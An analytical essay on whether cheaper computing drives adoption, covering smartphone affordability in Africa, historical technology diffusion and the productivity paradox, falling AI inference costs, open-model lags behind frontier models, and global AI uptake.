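Using the phone costs money too. In the world's least developed countries, most of which are in Africa, ITU puts the median price of a basic mobile data plan at 6.1 percent of average income. A year of data therefore costs 73 percent of one month's income, nearly three times the 26 percent for the phone itself. The two figures cover somewhat different countries and years, but they suggest that even if the phone were free, users would still pay most of the first year's cost.

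GSMA calculated that, before memory prices rose, a $30 phone could have been affordable for almost 1.6 billion more people and a $20 phone for 2.2 billion. Some people who could afford a phone would still not go online. Eleanya (2026), in *Africa’s $30 smartphone goal is becoming harder to achieve*, reported that rising costs had since made the $30 target harder to reach.

In GSMA's surveys, the cost of a handset was the largest barrier to using mobile internet, followed by a lack of digital skills. Low literacy, worries about safety and a shortage of relevant content also mattered. GSMA's members sell mobile service and would benefit from cheaper phones and lower taxes on them, so GSMA has a reason to stress handset prices. The answers are also hard to interpret, because someone who says a phone is too expensive may mean that it isn't worth the price, which depends partly on whether they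 can read and whether anything online is in their language.

The price of phones alone doesn't easily explain the gap between men and women in mobile internet use. In low- and middle-income countries, 810 million women don't use mobile internet, compared with 595 million men, according to GSMA's *810 million women still not using mobile internet*. Men and women see the same prices in shops, but women often have less money of their own, so the same phone is less affordable for them. No change in the cost of chips would remove that difference.

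### How long earlier technologies took

Most technologies have spread slowly. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries, from steamships and railways to personal computers and mobile phones. They estimated that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. Newer technologies were adopted sooner after invention than older ones, and differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

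A country with a short adoption lag gets a technology early but may use very little of it. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) measures lag and intensity of use separately. Over two centuries, the lags in poor countries moved closer to those in rich countries, but poor countries fell further behind in how intensively they used the technologies. The ITU figures fit this pattern. Mobile phones reached nearly every country within a few decades, yet a subscription in a low-income country carries about one-sixth as much data as one in a high-income country.

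Even in rich countries, a new technology can take decades to raise output. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) compared computers with electric motors in American factories. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories. David found no real effect on manufacturing productivity until the early 1920s, when slightly more than half of that power was electric.

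Existing factory buildings caused much of the delay. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. At first, owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some energy but left the work much as it was. The larger gains came after they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-story buildings and stop one machine without stopping the others. Owners had little reason to make these changes while their old factories were still usable.

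David's history shows that buying a new machine and reorganizing work around it are separate events that can be a generation apart. It doesn't predict how long that reorganization should take with computers, because the price of computing fell much faster than the price of electric power and a computer is easier to replace than a factory.

### The productivity paradox

The growth economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." By then, computing had been getting cheaper for four decades. The mismatch between the spread of computers and the productivity statistics became known as the productivity paradox.

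Simple arithmetic explains part of it. In standard growth accounting, the direct effect of computers on output is roughly:

contribution to growth = computers' share of costs × growth in the amount of computing

If computers account for 1 percent of a country's production costs and the amount of computing grows 30 percent a year, they add 0.3 percentage points to annual growth. That is useful but easy to miss in national statistics. An enormous increase in speed per dollar doesn't by itself change computers' share of costs.

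Productivity growth in the United States picked up between 1995 and 2005. Coyle and Hampton cite a 2013 review by Biagi, which concluded that information and communication technology played a major role, both because the industries that made it became more productive and because other industries invested heavily in it. In Europe, the effect varied by country and was generally smaller. Companies there could buy the same computers, so the price of computing does not easily explain the difference.

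Growth then slowed in many countries from the mid-2000s. In Britain, labor productivity growth in the information and communication sector more than halved between 1998–2007 and 2008–2019, according to work by Coyle and Mei that Coyle and Hampton describe. Some economists think that recent digital inventions are less productive than the great inventions of the 20th century, or that innovation has slowed. Others expect the benefits to arrive once companies have made the additional investments the technology needs.

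Coyle and Hampton agree with the second camp. They concluded that computing power is "in no way the binding constraint" on productivity, and that the obstacle is the need to invest in other things at the same time and to reorganize work. Their evidence for the first claim is good. Averaged across their four SPEC measures, the price of a unit of processor speed fell by a factor of about eight between 2005 and 2015, yet productivity growth slowed.

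The evidence for the positive half is less direct, because a price index for computing can't show whether companies are badly organized. Their own processor data also show prices falling more slowly after 2005 than before, and they mention van Ark's argument that slower price declines were one reason technology contributed less to growth. A slower fall in prices could therefore explain some of the slowdown, even if computing power wasn't the main constraint.

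Productivity statistics also miss some benefits. A free video call with a relative abroad adds almost nothing to measured output, but people may value it highly. The paradox therefore counts more against the claim that cheap computing made economies much more productive than against the claim that it improved people's lives.

### The case for price, and its limits

A smartphone needs a processor fast enough to run its software, and in 1985 nobody could have made such a processor at a price most people could afford. At the PC AT's price per unit of speed, a processor executing 3 billion instructions per second would cost about $65 million. Without cheaper chips, billions of people could not own smartphones, however good the networks and apps were.

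The timing also fits, since the central estimates for 1985 to 2022 place most of the fall in the price of computing before 2005, and smartphones spread afterward. Ownership is lowest where incomes are lowest, and phone sales in Africa fell when memory costs rose. BusinessDay's breakdown implies that roughly four out of five people who own a suitable device use it to go online, nearly 5 billion against about 1 billion who don't. Cheap chips were therefore necessary for smartphones to spread, and the price of the device influences who has one.

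When a technology spreads after computing gets cheaper, the timing is weaker evidence than it looks that the lower price caused the spread. The price of computing has fallen since the 1940s, so the fall came before every later event in the industry, including the launch of products that hardly anyone bought. Adoption also lowers prices. Large sales of phones paid for better chips and factories, which made the next phones cheaper.

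A more basic problem is that people chart falling prices for technologies that everyone now knows, and leave out those that never became cheap or became cheap and failed anyway. Suppose that of 100 new technologies, 40 become cheap and 10 of those spread widely, while only 2 of the 60 that stay expensive do.

| | Spread widely | Did not spread | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Became cheap | 10 | 30 | 40 |
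| Stayed expensive | 2 | 58 | 60 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

In this invented example, 25 percent of the cheap technologies spread, compared with only 3 percent of the expensive ones, so a lower price helps a great deal but doesn't guarantee success. Someone who looks only at the 12 successes may conclude that a falling price nearly guarantees success, because 83 percent of them became cheap. Nobody has a complete list of failed technologies from which to calculate the real percentages.

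Other things changed while chip prices fell. Prepaid plans let people without a bank account or a steady income buy a few minutes of calls at a time, and messaging apps gave them a reason to own a smartphone. Mobile networks also reached many more people. According to TelecomLead, the share of Africa's population without mobile internet coverage fell from 41 percent in 2015 to 9 percent in 2024, while the share with coverage who didn't use it rose by nearly 20 points to 64 percent. The share who were online therefore grew from about 15 percent to 27 percent.

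The share of people online nearly doubled, so the growing usage gap does not mean that fewer people wanted the internet. The gap grew because coverage rose by 32 percentage points and use by only about 12. The more recent figures in Telecompaper's *GSMA highlights 64% mobile internet usage gap in Africa* are almost the same, with 92 percent of people covered and 28 percent online. Coverage alone was not enough either, and a chart of chip prices can't separate the effect of coverage from the effects of phone prices, incomes and apps.

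Two studies come closer to separating the steps. *The Digital Provide* (Jensen, 2007) examined fishing towns in Kerala, India, where mobile service reached different stretches of coast at different times between 1997 and 2001. Once fishermen could call from their boats to find the best market, they no longer had to throw away unsold fish, and prices in different towns converged. Their profits rose about 8 percent, and consumers paid about 4 percent less. The phones were basic and had very little computing power, and the gains appeared when the network arrived.

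*Technology and Child Development* (Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues, 2017) studied a program that gave low-cost laptops to pupils in rural Peru. Some of the 318 primary schools in the study were chosen at random to receive them. With price no obstacle for these families, the number of computers per pupil rose from 0.12 to 1.18, and children used computers much more at school and at home. After 15 months, however, the study found no effect on the main outcome, test scores in mathematics and language, although there were some inconclusive signs of better general reasoning. A longer study might have found more, particularly if teachers had changed their lessons.

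### Data that would test the link

To find out how much the price of devices affects their spread, researchers would need figures for many countries over many years. For each country and year, they would need the shop price of the cheapest phone that runs a standard set of apps, including tax, along with incomes, data prices, network coverage and the share of people online. A simple model would be:

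ln(share online / share offline) = country effect + year effect + b × ln(entry price / income) + c × coverage + d × data price

The country effect accounts for lasting differences such as literacy, and the year effect accounts for changes that happen everywhere at once, such as the arrival of a popular app. If cheaper phones bring people online, b should be negative. Income should be measured for the poorer part of the population as well as on average, since people who are still offline tend to be poor.

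The model could also include the price per unit of speed as a separate term. If it did not help predict adoption once the model included the entry price, benchmark ratios would be a poor guide to adoption even where phone prices mattered a great deal. This would be hard to test because companies sell much the same chips all over the world, so the price per unit of speed changes in much the same way in every country and the year effect would absorb most of its variation.

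Local changes in price avoid this difficulty. Semafor reports that South Africa recently removed a luxury excise duty on the cheapest handsets. Researchers could compare sales of the newly exempt phones with sales of slightly more expensive ones, before and after the change. If sales of the exempt phones rose, researchers would still need a survey to learn whether the buyers were new to the internet or replacing an old phone.

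The memory shortage is a larger test of whether the entry price matters. If it does, growth in the number of users should slow most in countries where phones under $100 had the largest share of sales before the shortage. GSMA found that about 160 million people came online in 2025, down from 190 million in 2024, but memory prices rose sharply only toward the end of 2025, so the shortage can explain little of the slowdown. The 2026 figures will be the first to cover a full year of high memory prices.

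## How the comparison is used in forecasts about AI

Some forecasters compare today's most capable AI models to mainframes. The best models run on expensive chips in data centers, as the best computers once filled machine rooms, and these forecasters infer that the models' abilities will soon be cheap and available almost everywhere. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) make this comparison explicitly in *Intelligence per Watt*. They note that the computing done per watt doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2009, which let work move from mainframes to personal computers, and they suggest that AI may be near a similar turning point. They add that personal computers took over this work when they became good enough for their owners' needs, not when they became faster than mainframes.

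The analogy is used to make two claims. The first is that a fixed ability, such as answering a given set of science questions, will quickly become cheap. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* says that if the trends hold, "any AI capability that exists today will soon be available for very cheap." The second is that the gap between the owners of the best AI and everyone else will close. The history of computing supports only the first claim. A phone is now faster than a Cray-2, but governments still own supercomputers vastly faster than any phone.

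### Wider access and a moving frontier

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how an ability can spread while the richest developers stay ahead. In their model, money buys computing, and computing produces a trained AI model with a certain performance:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

The function f_h converts dollars into arithmetic operations and improves as compute per dollar rises. The function f_a converts those operations into performance and improves as researchers find better algorithms. Together, these improvements can lower costs quickly. For example, training a program to recognize 93 percent of the pictures in a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

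Better efficiency has two effects in the model. More people can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and everyone, including the biggest spenders, gets more performance for the same money (the performance effect).

Suppose training a model with a certain ability costs $1 billion today, and training efficiency improves tenfold every two years. A large lab can spend $100 million on a model, a smaller company $1 million and an individual $1,000.

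| Year | Cost of the ability | Who can afford it | Worth of the lab's $100 million at year-0 efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | Nobody | $100 million |
| 2 | $100 million | The lab | $1 billion |
| 6 | $1 million | The lab and the company | $100 billion |
| 12 | $1,000 | All three | $100 trillion |

The individual gets the ability ten years after the lab. By then, the lab can train a model with 100,000 times as much computing power as the individual, the same ratio as at the start.

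The example assumes constant budgets, but real budgets have grown. Pilz and colleagues report that large developers doubled their spending on training every two years. At that rate, the lab's advantage in the example would grow another 64-fold in 12 years. Total spending on computing has recently risen much faster. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

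The value of such an advantage depends on the task. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a larger budget now barely improves accuracy and smaller developers can catch up. In stock trading or lawsuits, a slightly better model may win most of the time.

The basic model also assumes that people can use only the AI they train themselves. In practice, companies sell access to their models or give it away in apps, and some publish a model's weights (the numbers set during training) so that anyone can download and run it. An ability can therefore reach the public long before ordinary people could afford to train a model that has it. For them, the cost of running a model matters more than the cost of training one.

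### The price of a given result

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly the cost of running AI models has fallen. Companies charge by the token, a word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes. To calculate the cost of running a model on a benchmark, the researchers multiplied the number of tokens it used, taken from Epoch AI's records, by the lowest price listed at the time by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. They recovered the old prices, which run from April 2024 to October 2025, from the Internet Archive.

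They then fitted a regression for each benchmark:

ln(price of running the benchmark) = a + b × ln[score / (1 − score)] + c × year

The coefficient c is the yearly change in price at a fixed score. The main estimates leave out any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one, because a buyer would have little reason to choose it.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price, best-value models | 90 percent confidence interval | Yearly fall, all models |
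|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | 1.6-fold |

Gundlach and colleagues summarize this as a 5- to 10-fold fall each year. Even the 5.3-fold rate is a logarithmic decline of 1.67 a year, more than twice the rate in the fastest decade of Nordhaus's series. The software result is based on only 13 prices and is consistent with no fall. The rate also varied with ability. On the science questions, the price of the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of the lowest fell only 1.7-fold.

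Other studies found declines of up to 1,000-fold a year, partly because they tracked the price per token. Newer models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer. If the price per token falls tenfold but a model writes five times as many tokens, the price of an answer only halves.

Cheaper hardware explains a fairly small part of the fall. To estimate it, Gundlach and colleagues looked at models with published weights. Many companies can run these, so competition should keep prices close to cost. On the science questions, the price fell 4.6-fold a year. They assumed that hardware costs fell 30 percent a year, a factor of 1 / 0.7 = 1.43, which leaves:

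4.6 / 1.43 ≈ 3.2

They attribute this remaining threefold gain to better algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, hardware accounts for ln(1.43) / ln(4.6), or 23 percent, of the total gain. The 30 percent figure comes from an Epoch AI study whose title describes a rise in performance per dollar rather than a fall in cost. Read that way, the factor would be 1.3 instead of 1.43, and hardware's share would be 17 percent. With the 49 percent yearly growth that Epoch AI later found for AI chips, the share would be 26 percent.

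The algorithmic estimate is less certain than this narrow range suggests. When the researchers included every model with published weights, not just the best-value ones, the price fell only 1.2-fold a year, a smaller drop than cheaper hardware alone should have produced. Still, the results for the best-value models weaken the analogy with mainframes, because phones became cheap computers mainly through better chips, while AI has become cheaper mostly through better software. The price of a given AI result would therefore keep falling even if chips improved more slowly.

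The cost of running the benchmarks on new models stayed flat or rose over the same period. The average cost for SWE-bench Verified barely changed, but testing some models cost thousands of dollars. Developers had used the efficiency gains, and more, to build larger models that reason for longer. Large mainframes also became faster without becoming cheaper.

A shortage of computing power could also stop prices from falling for a while, much as the memory shortage made cheap phones more expensive. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

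### How soon frontier abilities reach consumer hardware

In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best AI models with those that fit on one gaming graphics card, which then cost under $2,500. The small models caught up after 6 to 12 months. The lag was about 7 months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be closer to 12 months.

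The card's memory limits the size of the model it can run. Epoch AI estimates that a compressed model needs 0.54 bytes per weight, plus 6.6 gigabytes for the text it is working on and 2 gigabytes for other software. A 32-gigabyte card therefore has room for about 40 billion weights. A model that writes very long chains of reasoning can need 15 gigabytes for its text, which would reduce the limit to about 25 billion weights.

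Epoch AI's more recent figures cover models with published weights of any size, including many far too big for a gaming card. It found that these models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The lag is longer for some abilities, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives 6 to 7 months for cybersecurity and about 7 months for understanding photos of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can't see their questions in advance.

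Better software accounts for most of this progress too. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracked the best downloadable model that would run on the most expensive MacBook Pro, whose memory stayed at 128 gigabytes. Between May 2024 and May 2026, the best model's score on Artificial Analysis' index rose from 10 to 47. The article describes this as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months, more than twice as fast as Moore's law. But the index is not a count of anything, so a score 4.7 times as high doesn't mean 4.7 times as much intelligence.

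Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured how many of people's requests a small model can handle. The share rose from 23.2 percent in 2023 to 71.3 percent in 2025. Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold, with a 3.1-fold gain from better models and a 1.7-fold gain from better hardware. The study used single questions rather than long tasks, and for ordinary chat it compared the small models with a large downloadable model, not with the best closed ones. The results support the idea that much everyday use doesn't need the best AI, but they are weaker evidence that small models can replace the best ones on difficult work.

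These lags also matter for safety because Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous abilities to appear first in the models of the largest spenders and spread later. The lag is the time available to prepare defenses, and it may be short. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, a downloadable model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000, far less than training such a model.

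### Tenfold or a thousandfold by 2030

Other forecasts extrapolate compute per dollar itself. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a 2023 online essay, starts from a chart that the inventor Ray Kurzweil made famous. The chart begins in 1900, and its trend curves upward on a logarithmic scale, which means the doubling time keeps getting shorter. The essay put the doubling time in 2023 at 0.93 years, while recent studies had found two to three years. It projected a roughly 1,000-fold gain by 2030, compared with about tenfold at the rates in those studies.

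| Assumption | Doubling time | Gain in seven years |
|---|---|---|
| Slow end of the recent studies | 3 years | 5-fold |
| Fast end of the recent studies | 2 years | 11-fold |
| Epoch AI's rate for AI chips, 2023–25 | 1.7 years | 16-fold |
| The essay's 2023 rate, held constant | 0.93 years | 180-fold |
| Average rate needed for 1,000-fold | 0.70 years | 1,000-fold |

Even at the essay's own rate for 2023, the increase would fall well short of 1,000-fold unless growth sped up considerably. Its author called the numbers rough and said he had fitted the curve by eye.

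The upward bend depends partly on the choice of early machines. Mechanical calculators improved slowly before the 1940s and electronic computers improved quickly afterward, so a smooth curve through both has to get steeper. Within the electronic era, Nordhaus's rates rose and fell from decade to decade, and progress in ordinary processors slowed after 2005. Extending the 1965–75 trend in Nordhaus's data would have predicted a 38-fold fall in the price of computing over the next decade, but the price fell 8.7-fold. This contradicts the essay's claim that at any time in the past century, a ten-year forecast based on steady exponential growth would have been too low.

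The choice of the latest machine matters just as much. The essay ends its trend with the AMD RX 7600, a $270 gaming card that performs about 80 trillion operations per second for each $1,000. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of the time, cost about $30,600 and delivered only about 2.2 trillion per $1,000 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, based on a speed that a commenter gave. This 36-fold gap is more than three times the tenfold gain forecast by 2030.

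Different ways of counting operations can produce a similar gap for a single chip. The commenter listed three speeds for Nvidia's RTX 4090, a $1,600 gaming card: 82 trillion operations per second in general-purpose arithmetic, 661 trillion with 8-bit numbers in its AI units, and 1,321 trillion if those units can skip zeros. A trend that switched from the lowest to the highest figure would show a 16-fold gain without any change in the card. The essay's table lists the lowest figure as the card's 8-bit speed, which makes the H100 look 2.5 times better per dollar. With the highest 8-bit speeds for both, the RTX 4090 is about six times better per dollar.

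The essay reasonably argues that even if transistors can't shrink much further, as some people object, compute per dollar can still rise if chips get cheaper to make or sellers accept less profit. A commenter cited reports that profit made up 80 to 90 percent of the price of Nvidia's AI chips. Removing a 90 percent margin would raise compute per dollar tenfold, but that can happen only once, and a 1,000-fold gain would still need a 100-fold improvement from other sources.

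Evidence since 2023 favors the slower forecast. Compute per dollar for AI chips rises 3.3-fold in three years at Epoch AI's rate, but would rise more than ninefold at the essay's rate.

Extrapolating the fall in the price of AI results is even riskier, because Gundlach and colleagues had only about 18 months of data. Over five years, the confidence interval for the science questions would range from an 88-fold to about a 200,000-fold fall in price. Either would make today's results much cheaper, but the range is too wide for a useful forecast of any particular price.

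### Who uses AI

AI can spread much faster than computers did because people need only a phone and an internet connection to try a chatbot, which runs in a distant data center. In 1985, a household that wanted to use a PC AT had to buy one.

So far, AI has spread faster than earlier household technologies. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* estimated that 10 percent of Americans used ChatGPT every week within two years of its release, and 30 percent about six months later. The trend in earlier household technologies suggested that reaching these levels would take about 8 and 10.5 years. The comparison somewhat favors ChatGPT, since a household had to buy a refrigerator or a telephone, while ChatGPT is free and runs on devices that people already own. That difference is also the reason to expect AI to spread faster.

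Worldwide use of generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators, is still limited. Microsoft tracks it in 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026, 18.8 percent of people aged 15 to 64 used it, up from 17.8 percent in the first, as อินโฟเควสท์'s *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง UAE-สิงคโปร์นำ* (2026) reported. According to the ITU, 76 percent of the world's people are online. The two figures cover different age groups, but most people who could open a free chatbot evidently don't use one regularly, if at all.

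The price of AI doesn't explain differences in AI use between countries very well. According to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), 64.3 percent of working-age people in Singapore used AI, compared with 33.0 percent in the United States, which ranked 21st despite being home to several of the leading AI companies. Much the same free apps are available in both countries. The share was 28.8 percent in the Global North and 16.2 percent in the Global South, and the gap was widening. Cheaper AI would not fix the unreliable electricity, poor connections and lack of skills that, according to World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*, are among the obstacles to adoption in poorer countries.

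Most users don't have the best AI either. Epoch AI estimated that only about 5 percent of ChatGPT's users paid for it in April 2025. The rest mostly used weaker models or had strict limits on the better ones.

### What sets the pace of AI's effects

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but only as fast as people and organizations can change. They give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. They don't treat such obstacles as permanent, and ask how regulators could make drug testing faster.

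*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argued that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. One tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Making the tool cheaper would not have fixed this problem.

A milder form of this lag appears in offices. *Singapore workers among world's most active AI users* (Xinhua, 2026) describes a Microsoft survey in which 58 percent of AI users worldwide said they were producing work they could not have done a year earlier, but only 26 percent thought their leaders clearly agreed on an AI strategy. Microsoft sells AI to businesses and the answers are self-reported, but the pattern resembles the slow reorganization of factories around electric motors.

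The opposing view is that AI could become capable enough to overcome these obstacles itself. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies directly to the earlier essay. The journalist Derek Thompson, who admires the earlier essay, describes the opposing camp's main argument that once AI can write its own code, each generation could help build a better one, leading to superintelligence. This process, known as recursive self-improvement, could begin inside a few companies that already use their own models and can change their methods quickly, even if hospitals, schools and most businesses had not yet adopted AI. Electric motors offer no precedent, because a motor could not design a better motor or reorganize a factory.

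The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether AI can do AI research. Kapoor and colleagues take the possibility seriously, but they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers, where it has improved rapidly, and its performance on open-ended tasks. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. This is evidence against full automation of research today, although many useful parts of research, such as making a program run faster, have results that are easy to check. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests as models improve.
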